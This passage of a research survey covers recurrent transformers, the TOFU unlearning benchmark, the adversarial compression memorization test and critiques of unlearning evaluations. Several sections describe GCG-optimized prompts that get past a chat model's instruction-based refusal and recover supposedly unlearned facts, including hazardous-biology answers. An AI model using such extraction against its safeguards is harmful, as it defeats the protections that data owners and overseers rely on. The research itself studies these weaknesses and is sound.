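Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems, while the recurrent model at the same stage solved 9.0%. The recurrent model had an advantage in this comparison because it did far more computation per token. Its full training used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would need, yet on general tests it was only roughly comparable to OLMo-7B, an early seven-billion-parameter model. Recurrence reduced the number of parameters the model needed, but there is no sign that it reduced the amount of computation.

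Training was unstable at this scale too, and two attempts failed before the successful run. In one, the model learned to ignore the output of earlier iterations, so it predicted text no better with 32 iterations than with one.

Schwarzschild returned to recurrence as a co-author of the November 2025 paper on retrofitting it to pretrained language models. That paper and Huginn belong to the same line of research as his thesis.

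The connection is looser for much of the 2026 work, in which researchers often call repeated layers "loops". *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) treats Huginn as a leading example and describes two drawbacks of its approach. Each loop slows the model down by adding another full pass through the block, and standard software uses more memory because it stores separate intermediate results for every loop. The extra memory use may be avoidable, since Geiping and colleagues had limited Huginn to storing four iterations' worth of results at a time and its score on a conversation test did not fall.

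*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that also repeats a shared block and can run for more steps after training. It closely resembles Schwarzschild's networks, but the paper's comparison of methods places it closest to the Universal Transformer, a recurrent design from 2018 that predates his work. The 2026 model's block also receives information about which step it is on. Bansal and colleagues had designed the progressive loss to keep networks from relying on the step number, and Geiping and colleagues found that models given the step number could not extrapolate.

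The 2026 paper closest to the question of the thesis is *DART*, which concerns recurrent networks that are trained on easy problems and then given harder ones. Like the progressive loss, its method changes how a network is trained but not its recurrent architecture. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

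## Testing what language models forget and what they memorize

Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people request the deletion of their personal data. Removing that data from a language model is hard because what the model has learned is spread across billions of parameters, and retraining it without one person's data costs too much. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. In two papers from 2024, Schwarzschild and the same four co-authors studied how to tell whether a model has memorized a text and whether it has unlearned one.

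### Invented authors

Checking whether a model has forgotten a real person is hard because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained about that person, and training a second model without that data for comparison is prohibitively expensive. In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by inventing people.

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial version, it gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "tides". The researchers wanted the dataset to be the model's only source of knowledge about these people, so they set details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance and took words for the titles from real books.

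A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The pairs about these authors are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. The researcher also fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This retain model shows how a model behaves without training on the forget set. Making it takes little compute because the invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data.

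### Truth ratio, forget quality and model utility

A model can stop giving an answer while still holding the information. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to right and wrong answers. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. The truth ratio for a question q is

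R = average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where ã is a reworded correct answer, the average covers five wrong answers â, and the exponents adjust for length in tokens. The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning raises the probability of the original wording in particular. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still favors the truth.

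Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's across every question in the forget set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value. If the p-value is below 0.05, the distributions differ significantly and unlearning has failed. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference in truth ratios.

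Model utility measures what the model can still do. It combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answer (ROUGE), and a rescaled truth ratio. Each of these three scores is measured on the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about general facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one result near zero pulls the mean close to zero.

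### Why the first methods failed

Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods on Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same but also lowers the loss on examples from the retain set.
- KL minimization raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were before.
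- Preference optimization trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with phrases like "I'm not sure", and to keep answering the others correctly.

None of the unlearning methods was effective. When asked to forget 1% of the data, the models stayed useful, but forget quality remained below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and never exceeded 0.01 for Llama. Running the methods on Phi-1.5 for twice as long did not raise forget quality to 0.05. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable. One Llama model, asked about an author's future plans, ended its answer by repeating the word "running".

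The main difficulty was that the methods could not change what a model knew about some authors without affecting similar knowledge. When gradient difference removed 5% of the data from Llama, ROUGE scores fell sharply on the retain set and less on real authors, and hardly changed on general facts. Maini and colleagues point out that machine learning methods are designed to generalize, but unlearning requires a change that applies only to a few people.

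Later methods scored much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the 1% task.

### Weaknesses of forget quality

A model that produces gibberish can still have high forget quality. It may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so its truth ratios can match those of the retain model. Maini and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on model utility to detect such cases.

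Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a different weakness in the score, which depends heavily on how the test words the correct answer. They applied gradient ascent to a Llama model on the 1% task and reported forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is best. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still gave some of the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the reworded answers with the originals, the score dropped to −31.05.

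This model would still have failed TOFU's test, because its score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. The example is therefore a stronger argument against treating a better score as partial forgetting than against the 0.05 threshold. Cho and colleagues propose FADE, which samples answers from the unlearned model and the retain model and measures the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, existing methods often left models further from the retain model than they had been before unlearning.

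Low scores on individual answers can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers a question about an author's language. The probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's response still contained the key word, "English".

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning metrics on models whose exposure to the forget set was known. Maini, Lipton and Kolter, who had worked on TOFU with Schwarzschild, took part, but he did not. The truth ratio best separated models that had learned the facts from those that had not, scoring 0.95 out of 1. It did worse when the team retrained unlearned models on the forget set, because their truth ratios often recovered faster than those of a model that was new to the data. An older metric, extraction strength,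 had the best overall score.

### Memorization as compression

TOFU requires knowing what a model was taught and having a retain model for comparison, and neither is usually possible for a model trained on the web. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (NeurIPS 2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the model and the text in question.

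A common earlier test gives a model the first part of a passage and checks whether it continues exactly. A developer can evade it by blocking the exact continuation. Another definition counts a text as memorized if any prompt can produce it, but the prompt could simply contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore measure the length of the prompt. For a model M and a text y, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

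ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output y exactly, and both lengths are in tokens. The model must always choose its most probable next token, so chance plays no part. If 5 tokens are enough to produce a 20-token quotation, the ratio is 4. The team counts a training text as memorized if its ratio is above 1, though the definition allows other thresholds.

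Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a program called MiniPrompt searches for a short one. It starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG, the method that generates the adversarial suffixes the Maryland group had tried to defend against in 2023. If the prompt produces the text, the program searches again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more search steps. For the smaller models, the search took between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics processor.

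The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than measured. Failing to compress a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it. Replacing GCG with a random search gave slightly longer prompts but the same overall pattern.

There is no accepted list of memorized texts to check the measure against, so the team tested it on texts that seemed clearly memorized or clearly not. They used Pythia models, whose training data is public. MiniPrompt never compressed sentences from news articles published after training or random strings of tokens. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it compressed 47% of a set of famous quotations, with an average ratio of 1.17. Results for Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between those for the news and the quotations. Across four models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models had memorized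 more of the quotations, which agrees with earlier research.

When ChatGPT reworded the quotations, the share that compressed fell to 11% and the average ratio to 0.68. The team took this as evidence that the test detects exact wording more than general ideas. But the reworded versions were probably not in the training data, so the 11% seems to conflict with the team's statement that it never observed compression of text from outside the training data. Some rewordings may have stayed very close to the originals.

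### Unlearning that only looked successful

Schwarzschild and colleagues used the measure to look for what they call the "illusion of compliance", where a model appears to have lost a text that it still contains. In the simplest test, they told a Llama-2 chat model not to give famous quotes. The model refused an ordinary request, but MiniPrompt found a few extra tokens that made it produce the quotation anyway. The average ratios for five quotations were 6.54 in one condition and 4.74 in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure is for the test with the instruction. Both are well above 1, as expected, because the instruction doesn't change the model's parameters.

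They also applied gradient ascent to Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 5% task. After 16 training steps, the model could not exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but a considerable share were still compressible, so someone using only a completion test would have concluded too early that the unlearning had worked.

The third case was a Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. It still answered questions about the books correctly in Russian. With prompts optimized to force a cooperative reply, the team obtained 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. The share of Harry Potter text that MiniPrompt could compress was also nearly the same for both models.

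### Copyright and data use

Schwarzschild and colleagues intended the ratio partly as a tool for courts and regulators. They argue that training on a work differs from memorizing it, just as a comedian who learns from recordings of great performers differs from one who steals jokes. On this view, a work's presence in the training data does not settle whether a developer misused it, but if a short prompt can reproduce the work, the model must store it in some form. The researchers chose to count tokens because people without technical training can understand the result.

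Schwarzschild and his coauthors leave regulators and litigators to decide how much memorization should be unlawful. That choice matters because far fewer texts counted as memorized when the team required a higher ratio than SMAZ, an ordinary compression program, achieved on the same text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes ACR as a practical way to assess compliance with data-use rules. But MiniPrompt needs access to a model's parameters, so an outside party could not run it on a closed commercial model without the owner's cooperation or a court order.

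The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also treats memorization as compression. It compares exact memorization to lossless compression and near-exact memorization to nearly lossless compression. ACR covers only exact memorization, so a page reproduced with one word changed would not qualify as memorized.

### A rival definition

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues object that a short prompt cannot show whether a model has memorized a text or is generalizing. A model told to repeat "cat" 1,000 times can produce a long text from a few tokens without having memorized it. Schwarzschild and colleagues had noted a similar case, counting from 1 to 1,000, and set it aside because their main concern was creative work.

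Morris and colleagues instead measure how much a model knows about a text beyond what a good general model would know. Their definition of unintended memorization is

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length of the shortest encoding of text x in bits, θ is a reference model that stands for general knowledge, and θ̂ is the model under test. If the tested model shortens the encoding by 30 bits beyond what the reference model allows, it has memorized 30 bits about that text. In practice, the team estimates these lengths from the probabilities that the models assign. Small GPT-style models trained on random data, where there was nothing general to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

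This definition handles predictable text better, but the result depends on the choice of reference model. Schwarzschild and colleagues had rejected measures based on probabilities because small changes to a model can alter the probabilities without changing its most likely output, which a developer could exploit to hide memorization. ACR is harder to manipulate in this way and easier to explain in court, while the definition based on a reference model suits research on how much models store in total.

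### Faults in unlearning tests

The 2024 work used adversarial prompts to show that unlearning failed. In 2025, Feng, Xu and colleagues argued in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that attacks of this kind can give misleading results. Schwarzschild is seventh of the eight authors. As in his earlier work on data poisoning, the results depended heavily on the test conditions.

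One fault is that a test can supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. An existing attack added 100 optimized tokens to questions about hazardous biology and brought an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers the model got right. They also optimized a prompt on a model that had overfitted the test questions, then gave the prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can therefore raise scores without reversing any unlearning, though some of the gain may have come from knowledge the original model already had.

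Accuracy and ACR also vary with the form of the question. With the same kind of attack, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. One unlearning method, NPO, made correct answers harder to elicit in two multiple-choice formats but easier when the model had to write them out.

The third fault, spurious correlation, directly concerns TOFU. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the dataset, on up to 500 of them. Accuracy then rose significantly on the remaining questions, although facts about one author should not help a model answer questions about another. Retraining on the retain set could therefore improve answers about the forget set even after perfect unlearning. The multiple-choice questions may have added to the effect, since a model can learn their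 format or patterns in the wrong options.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the different ways people will use the model. They recommend that researchers report how much information an attack could add and give results for several question formats. They still consider ACR useful as a strict check because unlearning has failed if a text remains memorized afterward. However, the model may still know a text that no longer compresses.

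### How researchers use TOFU in 2026

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU is now maintained in OpenUnlearning, a shared code library that lets researchers run newer methods and metrics on the same data. Dorna and colleagues compared methods using a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility. The best method, SimNPO, scored 0.53 and gradient difference scored 0.009, compared with 0.58 for the retain model, though the ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on how the team combined the scores.

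Much of the 2026 work uses TOFU to study what its original metrics miss. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of unlearned models. The classifiers could still identify data from the forget set, even when forget quality suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) criticize TOFU and similar benchmarks for asking almost only questions that name the person. TOFU's questions do this because the instructions to GPT-4 required the author's full name. When Maharjan and Liu described real people without naming them, unlearned versions of one reasoning model inferred the supposedly forgotten names of popular figures in over 74% of cases.

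TOFU also supplies the forget set, so Maini and colleagues did not address how to find the right data. A real request may name only a song or a book. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 4,616 popular songs and 50 books. Lyrics turned up in news articles, reviews and computer code, so removing the official copy would not be enough. Unlearning with forget sets built by searching for matching text often suppressed the songs and books only weakly. Using the exact passages from the evaluation suppressed them almost completely, but also affected other works and reduced some models' general abilities.
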